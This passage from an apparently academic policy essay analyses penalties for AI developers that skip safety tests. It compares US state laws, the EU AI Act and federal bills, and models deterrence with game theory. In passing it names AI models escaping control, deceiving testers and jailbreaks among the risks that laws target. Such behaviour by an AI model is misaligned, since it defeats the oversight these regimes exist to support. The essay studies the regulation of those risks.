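A legislature can write one general offence of endangering others, separate offences for particular risky acts, or both, as Cahill explains in the *University of Colorado Law Review*. A general offence would be hard to use against a developer that skipped testing, because the prosecutor would have to show that the release was dangerous, and the best evidence might be the result of the test the developer never ran.

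The developer's state of mind is another obstacle. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, argues that people are reckless only if they reasonably believe they are exposing others to a risk of harm. A developer that never looked for a danger may have no such belief, and would then have a stronger defence than one that looked and released anyway. This defence would be weak if the company's previous model had already come close to a level of concern. A specific offence of releasing a model without a required test avoids both obstacles, because the prosecutor only has to prove that the test was not done. It also covers some releases that put nobody in danger.

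### Acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them

Lawyers call an act *malum prohibitum* if it is wrong only because a law prohibits it. Filing a test report a day late is an example, since the deadline matters only because the law set it. Faking the results would be wrong even if no law prohibited it. Skipping tests can be wrong in either way. Releasing a model that shows clear signs of danger without checking it is wrong whatever the statute says, but omitting one prescribed test on a weak model may be harmless.

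*'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) separates two reasons for making something a crime. The conduct may itself be harmful, or criminalising it may be an efficient way to prevent harm. For example, a good driver may harm nobody by going slightly over the speed limit on an empty road, but a fixed limit that binds good drivers too can reduce crashes. Requiring every frontier model to undergo the same tests has a similar justification.

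Duff and Marshall argue that preventing harm is a reason to regulate conduct but not, by itself, to criminalize it. Because criminal law censures people, legislators should use it only against wrongful conduct. Anyone who wants criminal penalties for skipped tests therefore has to explain why breaking the testing rule is wrong, as well as why the rule is useful.

Supporters of such penalties can argue that a company that breaks a reasonable safety rule is judging its own case. Klosko cites extensive research showing that people judge moral questions in ways that suit their own interests. A developer in a hurry is a poor judge of whether its model needs testing, just as a speeding driver is a poor judge of his own skill.

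Opponents can reply that legislators misjudge risks too, so a breach may show only that the rule was a bad one. They can add that a conviction will carry less shame if companies are often convicted over paperwork. Joel Feinberg's version of the harm principle also helps their case, because it supports using criminal law to prevent harm only when no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values. A civil penalty might be such a means. Supporters have the better argument about rules that stop developers from judging danger for themselves, but that argument does little to justify punishing companies for missing a deadline or using the wrong format.

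### Three developers

If a developer skips a required test and the model proves harmless, the developer still deserves punishment under the fair-play argument, because it avoided a cost that its rivals paid. It is harder to say whether the developer endangered anyone. The model never had the dangerous ability, so one could argue that there was never a risk, only ignorance about what the model could do. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that the usual understanding of risk as probability cannot account for most endangerment offences.

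It seems more sensible to judge the developer by the evidence it had at the time than by whether its model turned out to be dangerous. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend has done wrong even if the road is clear. Skipping tests was a similar gamble if the developer's previous model was nearly dangerous, but carried little risk if the new one was weaker than models already on sale. The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal codes, requires courts to dismiss a case if the conduct neither caused nor threatened the harm that the offence was meant to prevent. A harmless model threatens no attack, so dismissal could depend on whether the legislature's stated aim was to prevent attacks or to prevent unchecked releases.

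A developer that tests thoroughly but shares nothing has not normally endangered anyone. The exception is a developer that finds a danger likely to exist in its rivals' models too, such as a jailbreak that works on all of them, and keeps quiet about it. Whether a developer that shares nothing has acted unfairly depends on whether it uses what others share. Even then, it can argue that careful testing is its contribution, since the whole industry gains from fewer accidents.

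Klosko discusses a runner who benefits when his neighbours clean the local paths, but bakes them cakes instead of joining in. Klosko finds this unobjectionable in a small, informal scheme. In a large scheme that supplies something essential, he thinks people should follow democratically settled rules, because people who choose their own contributions overrate them and may leave necessary work undone. A developer that contributes in some other way instead of sharing its evaluations therefore has a reasonable defence until the law requires sharing, but a poor one afterwards.

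A developer that publishes a method without conditions invites everyone to use it, so a small entrant that relies on the method isn't free-riding. Jones's case is different because his neighbours dug the well for people who would help to pay for it. If the developer asked users to report any flaws they found, an entrant that ignored the request would be free-riding. Simmons thinks burdens should be in proportion to benefits, so a small entrant's share would still be small.

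A small new company that runs safety tests published by others still protects the public, and punishing it for using them would discourage testing. But its size does not excuse relying on those tests if it knows they miss a serious danger in its model, because an attacker could do as much damage with a small company's model as with a large one's.

### Civil or criminal treatment

The case for punishment is strongest when a developer skips a compulsory test on a model it has reason to think is dangerous, because it gains an unfair advantage over its rivals and puts other people at risk. Neither reason justifies punishing a new entrant that properly uses freely available safety methods. The two reasons lead to different conclusions about a developer that shares nothing when the law requires it to share, because it has treated the others unfairly but may have put nobody at risk.

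Unfairness between companies should mostly be handled with civil penalties, because the advantage is largely commercial and the state can take the money back without a criminal conviction. Morris thought that punishment should partly reflect the offender's state of mind, so criminal charges could be justified against a company that deliberately cheats, as they are for tax fraud.

Endangerment is a better basis for criminal law than free-riding, because taking back a company's profits does not address the wrong of risking strangers' lives. A conviction is most clearly justified when a developer saw warning signs and released the model without checking it, or hid a result that showed a serious danger. Punishment without fault needs a separate justification. A civil penalty is enough for a late report or a skipped test on a plainly weak model, whether the wrong is seen as endangerment or free-riding.

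## What current laws and bills require and punish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that carries civil penalties. None of these laws lists tests that a developer must run before releasing a model. The European Union requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models and can fine them far more than the states can. Several bills in the US Congress would add fines for each day of a violation or let officials halt a model.

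### California: a plan the developer writes itself

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it uses outside testers. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaped control.

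The law specifies which topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. One company could promise to simulate an entire bioweapon attack for every model, another could promise to run a few benchmarks, and both would probably comply.

A large developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. It may publish the report on the day of release, so it doesn't have to show the results to anyone outside the company before then. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

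These summaries cover only assessments the developer made under its framework. A developer that runs a test outside the framework and gets an alarming result doesn't have to include it. But the developer would break the law by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from the model, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer owes a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report a serious incident within 15 days, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a report left unpublished for a month counts as one violation or thirty.

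A developer can also weaken its framework at any time without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company running late could apparently drop a planned test, release the model, and publish the change a few weeks later. Vague promises carry less legal risk than specific ones. Skipping an uplift trial breaks the law if the company promised one for every model, but probably doesn't if it promised trials "where appropriate".

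SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, with revenue of $400 million for example, must still publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a poor way to identify them, because a well-funded newcomer can train a very powerful model before it has many customers. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

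### New York and Illinois: a regulator and an auditor

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reuses most of California's wording. Developers must describe their methods "in detail" and have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

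A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the office can make its own rules. New York could therefore demand fuller reports on testing without passing another statute. But the act mentions only additional reporting and publication requirements, not a power to prescribe tests, so a rule prescribing them would probably be challenged in court.

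A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a developer goes without a current statement.

Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

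The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with redactions, and the state also receives the redacted version.

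Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor checks whether the developer met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its framework, but not whether the framework's tests were good enough. A company that promised to run two benchmarks and did would pass, even if most experts thought its model needed a much harder test.

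A developer that fails to get an audit faces the same penalties as for other violations, up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An unfavorable audit report brings no penalty by itself, though it would give the attorney general a good starting point for an investigation.

Legislators in California and New York cut the penalties before the laws were final. The maximum in California's SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports equally deep cuts in New York, from original maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) says New York's governor pressed for the lower sums, and calls the resulting stakes "modest".

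### The European Union: a duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most capable models and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

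*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company that supplies such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to evaluate applies even if the company's own plan omits evaluation.

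The phrase "state of the art" doesn't specify how many tests a developer must run or for how long, but the EU's Code of Practice gives a benchmark of 20 business days. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs may rely on it to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must convince the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

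A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but the company loses its easiest way of showing compliance. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. That could help a company that made serious commitments and kept most of them, or hurt one that signed the Code and then ignored it.

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company that gives it misleading information, ignores its requests for documents, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the Commission alone supervises and fines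 these companies, so national authorities can't bring competing cases.

The EU law is weaker on models that stay inside the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, whereas the three American states require regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Article 55 also doesn't require companies to publish their test results, and officials must keep confidential any information they obtain under it.

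| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| **Testing** | What the developer's framework promises | Same | Same, with a yearly audit | State-of-the-art evaluation |
| **Disclosure to the public** | Framework; summaries of assessments and results | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | None under Article 55 |
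| **Disclosure to authorities** | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus redacted audit report | Serious incidents without undue delay; documents on request |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
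| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Failing to test, breaking a plan and lying about it

Of these four laws, only the EU's punishes failure to test as such. The state laws punish a developer for breaking its own testing plan or for giving a false account of what it did.

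A developer might skip a biological weapons test to launch a model two weeks earlier. In the EU, the Commission would ask whether a state-of-the-art evaluation of that model would have included the test, and whether the company was at least negligent in leaving it out. In California, the attorney general would first check whether the company had promised the test in its framework. If it had, skipping the test broke the law, but if the framework never mentioned the test, the company can publish an honest report that leaves it out without penalty.

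All three states can penalise a company for falsely reporting that it ran a test. The EU can too, if the company makes the same false claim in response to a request from the Commission. The states also penalise incomplete reports, such as one that leaves out a bad result from a test the company ran as planned.

False statements are the easiest violation to define, because an investigator only has to compare them with the company's records. A duty to test is harder to apply, because someone must decide what the state of the art required on the day of release, and experts will often disagree. But a law that punishes only lies and broken promises has no effect on a developer that is open about promising little.

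None of the four laws requires a developer to share its methods or full results with other developers. But rivals, including those too small to face a penalty, can learn something for free from the summaries that the states require.

### Proposals for daily fines

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would set a minimum fine rather than a maximum, at $1 million for each day of a violation. It would apply to anyone who builds a system using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

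Each developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs) on request. It couldn't release a system until it had complied. The department would test for risks such as deception, loss of control and usefulness to a foreign enemy, and give the developer a formal report.

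The bill sets no pass mark, though, so a developer could release a model the day after it did badly in testing. The fine would apply to any developer that refused to let the government test its model, even if the model was harmless. The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

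A June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined the state approach with daily fines. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months. A developer that failed to comply could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The daily rate would avoid disputes over whether a month's delay counts as one violation or thirty.

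The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their AI systems, with penalties of $2 million a day and $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company could meet this requirement without ever testing its model for weapons knowledge, although it would presumably have to test the shutdown mechanism.

New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a successor to the RAISE Act, would add daily fines and require certification by a company officer. Certification would put an individual at risk, because a named officer would have to vouch for the company.

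Daily fines suit a duty that a developer can still perform, such as filing an overdue report or letting inspectors in, because the sum grows until the developer acts. They work less well for a skipped pre-deployment test, because a test run once the model is on sale can still find a danger but can't undo the weeks in which customers already had access. A legislature would also have to decide whether the fines stop when the developer withdraws the model or when it finishes the test.

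### Proposals for orders to stop

Later in 2026, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act went before the House. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The $1 million daily maximum comes from their June draft, and the FRONTIER Act may set a different amount.

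The Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after an AI system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, protects developers most, because only a judge could halt a model.

An official can act faster than a court, which matters if a model has escaped control or is attacking computer networks. Requiring a judge's approval gives companies more protection from an official who exaggerates a danger to punish them for other reasons. A legislature could get both speed and protection by letting an official halt a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

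Emergency orders are a poor penalty for skipped tests because they depend on evidence of danger. A developer that never tested for a dangerous ability leaves the Commerce Secretary less evidence to find, so it may be harder to stop than one that tested and reported honestly. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by forbidding release until the developer has taken part in the testing programme, so an official would need to prove only that the developer had not taken part.

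Some proposals would add criminal penalties. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, and a proposal to ban superintelligence includes prison terms. Both depend on deciding who within a company should answer for its conduct.

### The bills after the November elections

No federal bill described here had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills still pending when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

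Democrats still can't enact a penalty alone. They are four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take roughly 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with Republican co-sponsors is therefore more likely to pass than its penalties alone would suggest.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say Trahan is revising the bill and may go ahead without her co-author, Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

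Representative Ted Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was introduced in September 2025 and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the others, it will have to be reintroduced. AEGIS is a company's draft, and RAISE Act 2.0 is still a proposal.

Other plans are at an earlier stage. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework that would require developers to report serious safety and security incidents promptly. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violating them. Of these three plans, Wiener's comes closest to penalizing inadequate safety work rather than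 inadequate reporting.

States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in five, including Texas and Ohio. An attorney general can enforce a frontier AI law only if the state has one, so states without one would have to pass it before imposing new penalties.

The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary alternative to these laws and bills. The signatories promised internal controls and outside audits, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking that promise. The audits could reassure developers in an assurance game, but they wouldn't remove the gain from skipping tests in a prisoner's dilemma. A large developer that falsely claimed to be keeping its safety promises could still be penalised under existing California law for making a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic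 risk.

### Transparency first, or a minimum standard

The case for starting with transparency is that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. Test methods change within months, and a statute can take years to amend. If a legislature required the wrong test, developers would have their few experts spend time on it and might neglect a better one. A law based on each developer's own framework lets safety staff change their methods as they learn.

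Transparency requirements also give lawmakers information for later laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of serious incidents starting in January 2027, and the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions. Even the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would impose fines, presents testing mainly as a way to gather evidence for Congress.

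SB 53's findings justify the law by noting that the leading developers had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily, but that some of their reports were inconsistent or incomplete. Making this practice compulsory adds little burden for careful companies and lets the state penalise a company that abandons it.

Critics can answer that a transparency law only makes developers report information they already have. If no developer runs a difficult test, no report will contain its results, and legislators will not learn whether to require it. Developers also have an incentive to promise less than they would without the law, because breaking any promise in the framework can lead to a penalty. A careful company therefore carries more legal risk than a careless one, which makes free-riding more attractive.

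An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also by Wiener, was stricter. It would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the narrower replacement satisfied some critics but not all. The June 2026 draft in Congress drew similar complaints, including from a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

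These laws are too new to settle the argument. California's has been in force for less than a year, New York's hasn't started, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The objection that testing methods are unsettled is strong against a statute that lists particular benchmarks or trials, but much weaker against a duty to test for particular dangers, because all three states have already agreed on a list of those: weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and escape from control.

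A legislature could require every frontier developer to test for these dangers before release but let each developer choose its methods. The yearly auditor could then judge whether those methods were reasonable, as well as whether the developer followed its plan. This would set a minimum standard without writing specific test methods into law. It would also give auditors a great deal of power, and there may not be enough qualified auditors.

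### How federal override would affect penalties

The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that states would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate models at and after release. States probably could not have required companies to follow a framework during development. They might still have been able to require a published report at release, though companies would surely have challenged that requirement.

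The federal maximum would have been higher for a long violation. Failing to produce a required document for thirty days could have cost a developer $30 million per violation under the draft, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the month as a single violation. But the federal duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

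Supporters of a federal override object to a patchwork of state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, warned that regulating through 50 different laws would leave America behind China. From 2028, a large developer that releases a model without a required report could owe penalties in all three states that have such laws, totaling up to $3 million for a first violation and up to $7 million for a later one. These sums are too small to justify much of the case for an override. The cost of complying with different rules would be a better argument if more states wrote their own, but the three existing laws are nearly identical.

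Opponents worry more about who would enforce the rules. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been a backstop for 20 years while Congress stalled. His point also applies to penalties, because if only a federal agency can act and it chooses not to, a developer that skips its tests pays nothing, however high the maximum fine. With several enforcers, the developer would escape a penalty only if all of them chose not to act.

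California's law allows the state to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, which developers may choose to follow instead. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal standard also violates the California law, so the state attorney general can seek a penalty even if no federal official does.

Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This would allow states to keep or adopt tougher penalties, but Congress would have to define "less strict" carefully. A state might require better audits than the federal law but set a much lower maximum fine. If a court compared only the fines, the state would lose its audit requirement too.

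## How large a penalty must be to change the choice

A fine deters a developer that cares only about profit if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker put this idea in mathematical form in 1968. If F is the fine and q is the probability that a developer that breaks the rule will have to pay it, the expected penalty is qF. For a $100 million fine that one offender in four pays, the expected penalty is $25 million.

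In the earlier example of two competing developers, skipping tests earns a developer an extra $200 million if its rival tests ($800 million instead of $600 million) and an extra $300 million if its rival skips ($400 million instead of $100 million). The expected penalty must therefore exceed $200 million to make testing the better choice when the rival tests, and $300 million to make it the better choice whatever the rival does.

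| Expected penalty | Best choice if the rival tests | Best choice if the rival skips | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $200 million | Skip | Skip | Prisoner's dilemma |
| $200 million to $300 million | Test | Skip | Assurance game |
| Above $300 million | Test | Test | Testing is always best |

In the middle range, both developers may still skip testing, because each tests only if it thinks the other is likely enough to test. Let x be the expected penalty in hundreds of millions of dollars and p the probability that the rival will test. Testing pays 1 + 5p on average and skipping pays 4 + 4p − x, so testing is better when p is above 3 − x. With an expected penalty of $250 million, testing is better only if the developer is more than 50% sure that its rival will test. Each further $10 million lowers that threshold by ten percentage points.

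If one offender in four pays the penalty F, then F must exceed $800 million to create an assurance game, in which testing is a developer's best choice if its rival also tests. F must exceed $1.2 billion to make testing the best choice whatever the rival does.

### Fixed, daily and turnover-based fines

The $1.2 billion figure is useful for comparing penalty designs, but it isn't a recommendation for a real statute because the payoffs are invented. The table shows four designs applied to a developer that has a turnover of $40 billion and leaves a violation uncorrected for 30 days, again assuming q is one in four. The $20 million daily rate is hypothetical, and the other penalties resemble maximums in current laws and bills.

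| Design | Largest fine | Expected penalty | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $1 million | $250,000 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | $7.5 million | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| $20 million a day | $600 million | $150 million | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $300 million | On the upper threshold |

The two smallest fines would not change the choice even if every offender paid, since $30 million is far less than the $200 million gain. The $20 million daily rate would create an assurance game if more than a third of offenders paid, and would make testing the best choice whatever other developers did if more than half paid. The turnover-based fine barely reaches the upper threshold, and only if the regulator imposes the maximum. If the regulator usually charged half the maximum, more than half of offenders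 would have to pay.

A daily fine has the advantage of growing the longer an untested model stays on the market, as the developer's gain probably does. But the rate matters. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, or about $110 million a day, a fine of $1 million a day is less than 1% of sales. At that rate, the fine would take 1,200 days to reach $1.2 billion, compared with 60 days at $20 million a day.

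A turnover-based fine keeps up with a company's growth without any change in the law. But turnover may have little to do with what the company gains by skipping a test. A newcomer with $400 million in turnover would owe at most $12 million at 3%, though it might be competing for the same customers as a company a hundred times its size. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million is only slightly higher. A fine based on the profit from the untested model would fit Becker's rule better, but someone would have to work out how much of that profit came from skipping the test.

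The necessary fine is the gain divided by q, so it changes a great deal with both.

| Gain from skipping | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50 million | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $50 million | $500 million | $200 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $300 million | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million | $300 million |

The first row roughly represents a developer that skips tests only to save the cost of running them. A fine of $1 million a day for 30 days would deter this developer at a q of 25%, but it would have almost no effect on one that skips tests to launch first. Whether the daily fines in the current bills are too small therefore depends mostly on why developers skip tests.

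Delay weakens a fine's deterrent effect. If a developer discounts future money by 10% a year and litigation postpones payment by three years, a fine of about $1.6 billion deters no more than $1.2 billion paid immediately.

Bad publicity lowers the fine needed. If exposure would cost the developer $800 million in lost business on top of the fine, the fine would need to exceed only $400 million at a q of 25%. Exposure does not have this effect if customers trust every developer equally. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this kind of loss with simulated populations of developers and users. Media coverage made developers safer in the model, except when the coverage was unreliable or when following the news or making products safe cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites a related result, in which developers acted safely only if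 users' trust in them depended on how effective the regulators were.

### Where fines stop working

A company can't pay more than it has, so a fine of $12 billion would deter a start-up with $500 million in assets no more than a fine of $1.2 billion would. At a q of 25%, the expected cost of either fine is $125 million, which is below both thresholds in the example. Raising F would not increase that cost, but raising q to 60% would increase it to $300 million.

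Fines are also a weak deterrent to a developer that expects a decisive lead. Suppose the only developer to skip testing would earn $8 billion instead of $800 million. Skipping would then earn it $7.4 billion more than testing, and at a q of 25% the fine would have to exceed $29.6 billion, about three-quarters of the large developer's annual turnover. Such a developer may also expect its lead to bring it enough money and political influence to avoid paying, which lowers q.

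Pham and colleagues list the payoffs for each round of the race game used in the experiments with people and language models. An unsafe move earns 2.4 units instead of 1.0 if the rival plays safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival doesn't. An expected fine of 1.4 units would cancel this immediate gain in both cases. However, a single unsafe move can also win the race, which was worth about 40 units in the earlier nine-round example, and the fine would have to be nearly 30 times as large to cancel that. A legislature that bases its fine on the price of a skipped test could likewise set it too low by leaving out the value of winning.

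A developer may also treat a fine as a price. If it gains $200 million by skipping a test and expects to pay $150 million for it, it can include the fine in its launch budget. Under Becker's rule, the answer is a larger fine. But the fine may also have weakened the moral reason to obey. An engineer who would refuse to skip a test because it was wrong may agree once the company treats the breach as an ordinary business cost. Daily fines seem particularly likely to have this effect, because the company can calculate what each extra day on the market will cost.

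### Orders that delay release

An order that keeps a model off the market takes away the gain from skipping tests. Suppose one of two developers skips testing, and a regulator catches it with probability q and orders it to withdraw its model for long enough that the two developers' payoffs swap. The developer that skipped then earns 1 and the one that tested earns 8. Skipping earns 8 − 7q on average, which is less than the 6 from testing once q is above 2/7, or about 29%. Unlike a fine, the order's effect doesn't depend on how much money the company has, and it returns the lost customers to the developer that tested.

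When a rival skips testing, q must be higher for testing to be the better choice. If the regulator catches each developer independently, and two developers that both have to withdraw still earn $4 billion each, q must be above about 46%. The threshold rises to about 94% if a decisive lead would earn $8 billion for a lone skipper that escapes the order.

These figures apply to orders issued after release. If the developer must instead show completed tests before release, the regulator doesn't have to discover that tests were skipped, because the application will show which are missing. A developer could still fake its results or run poor tests. It could also gain a lead by using the model internally, unless the requirement covers internal use.

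A delay can cost much more than the government intended. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026). An order issued over skipped tests could affect paying customers just as widely, though this one wasn't a penalty for skipping tests. A government can delay only the companies within its reach. A few weeks after the restriction, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and published the weights.

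### Slowing down unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a sanction that is more like a delay than a fine. In the basic race model they started from, losing a round's market income matters little compared with the prize, so they made the sanction reduce a developer's speed.

Their model adds a punisher, which always develops safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishing also slows the punisher. For example, if the sanction cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's speed only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher moves ahead. As before, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

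When the sanction slows both sides equally, punishers spread at the expense of unsafe developers if the probability of disaster is above

1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where s is the unsafe developer's normal speed, W the number of steps to the prize and r the number of rounds that the slowed race takes. Without a sanction, r is W/s and the boundary is the familiar 78% for a speed of 1.5. If W is 100 and the sanction takes 1 from each speed, the race takes 198 rounds and the boundary falls to about 60%. The punisher comes to a complete halt in this case and still loses the race. The sanction works anyway because the winner has to wait longer for its prize. If the sanction stops both developers for good, the boundary falls to 33%, and the whole dilemma region disappears.

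When all developers are safe, those that never punish do just as well as punishers, so the willingness to punish can fade and unsafe developers can return. A public regulator with a steady budget would avoid this cycle.

The main danger in the model is over-regulation. If punishment burdens the punisher little and is very effective, it also eliminates unsafe development where the probability of disaster is below 33%. Developers as a group earn more from unsafe development in that range, so Han and colleagues count stopping it as a loss of useful innovation.

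Like the basic race model, this one leaves out harm to the public. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders, some of the regulation it counts as excessive is justified. The warning about over-regulation is more convincing for a rule that requires expensive tests on plainly weak AI systems. The model also assumes that developers always see what their rivals did in the previous round, but they would have difficulty seeing that a private company had skipped tests.

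### Rewarding safe developers

Han and colleagues also tried rewards. A rewarder always develops safely and speeds up safe rivals, but loses some of its own speed. The researchers suggest that real rewards could be support, shared knowledge or staff. Rewarders do better than unsafe developers when the probability of disaster is above 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s), where g is the speed a reward adds and k is the speed the rewarder loses. With g at 3, k at 1.5 and s at 1.5, rewards lower the boundary from 78% to 44%.

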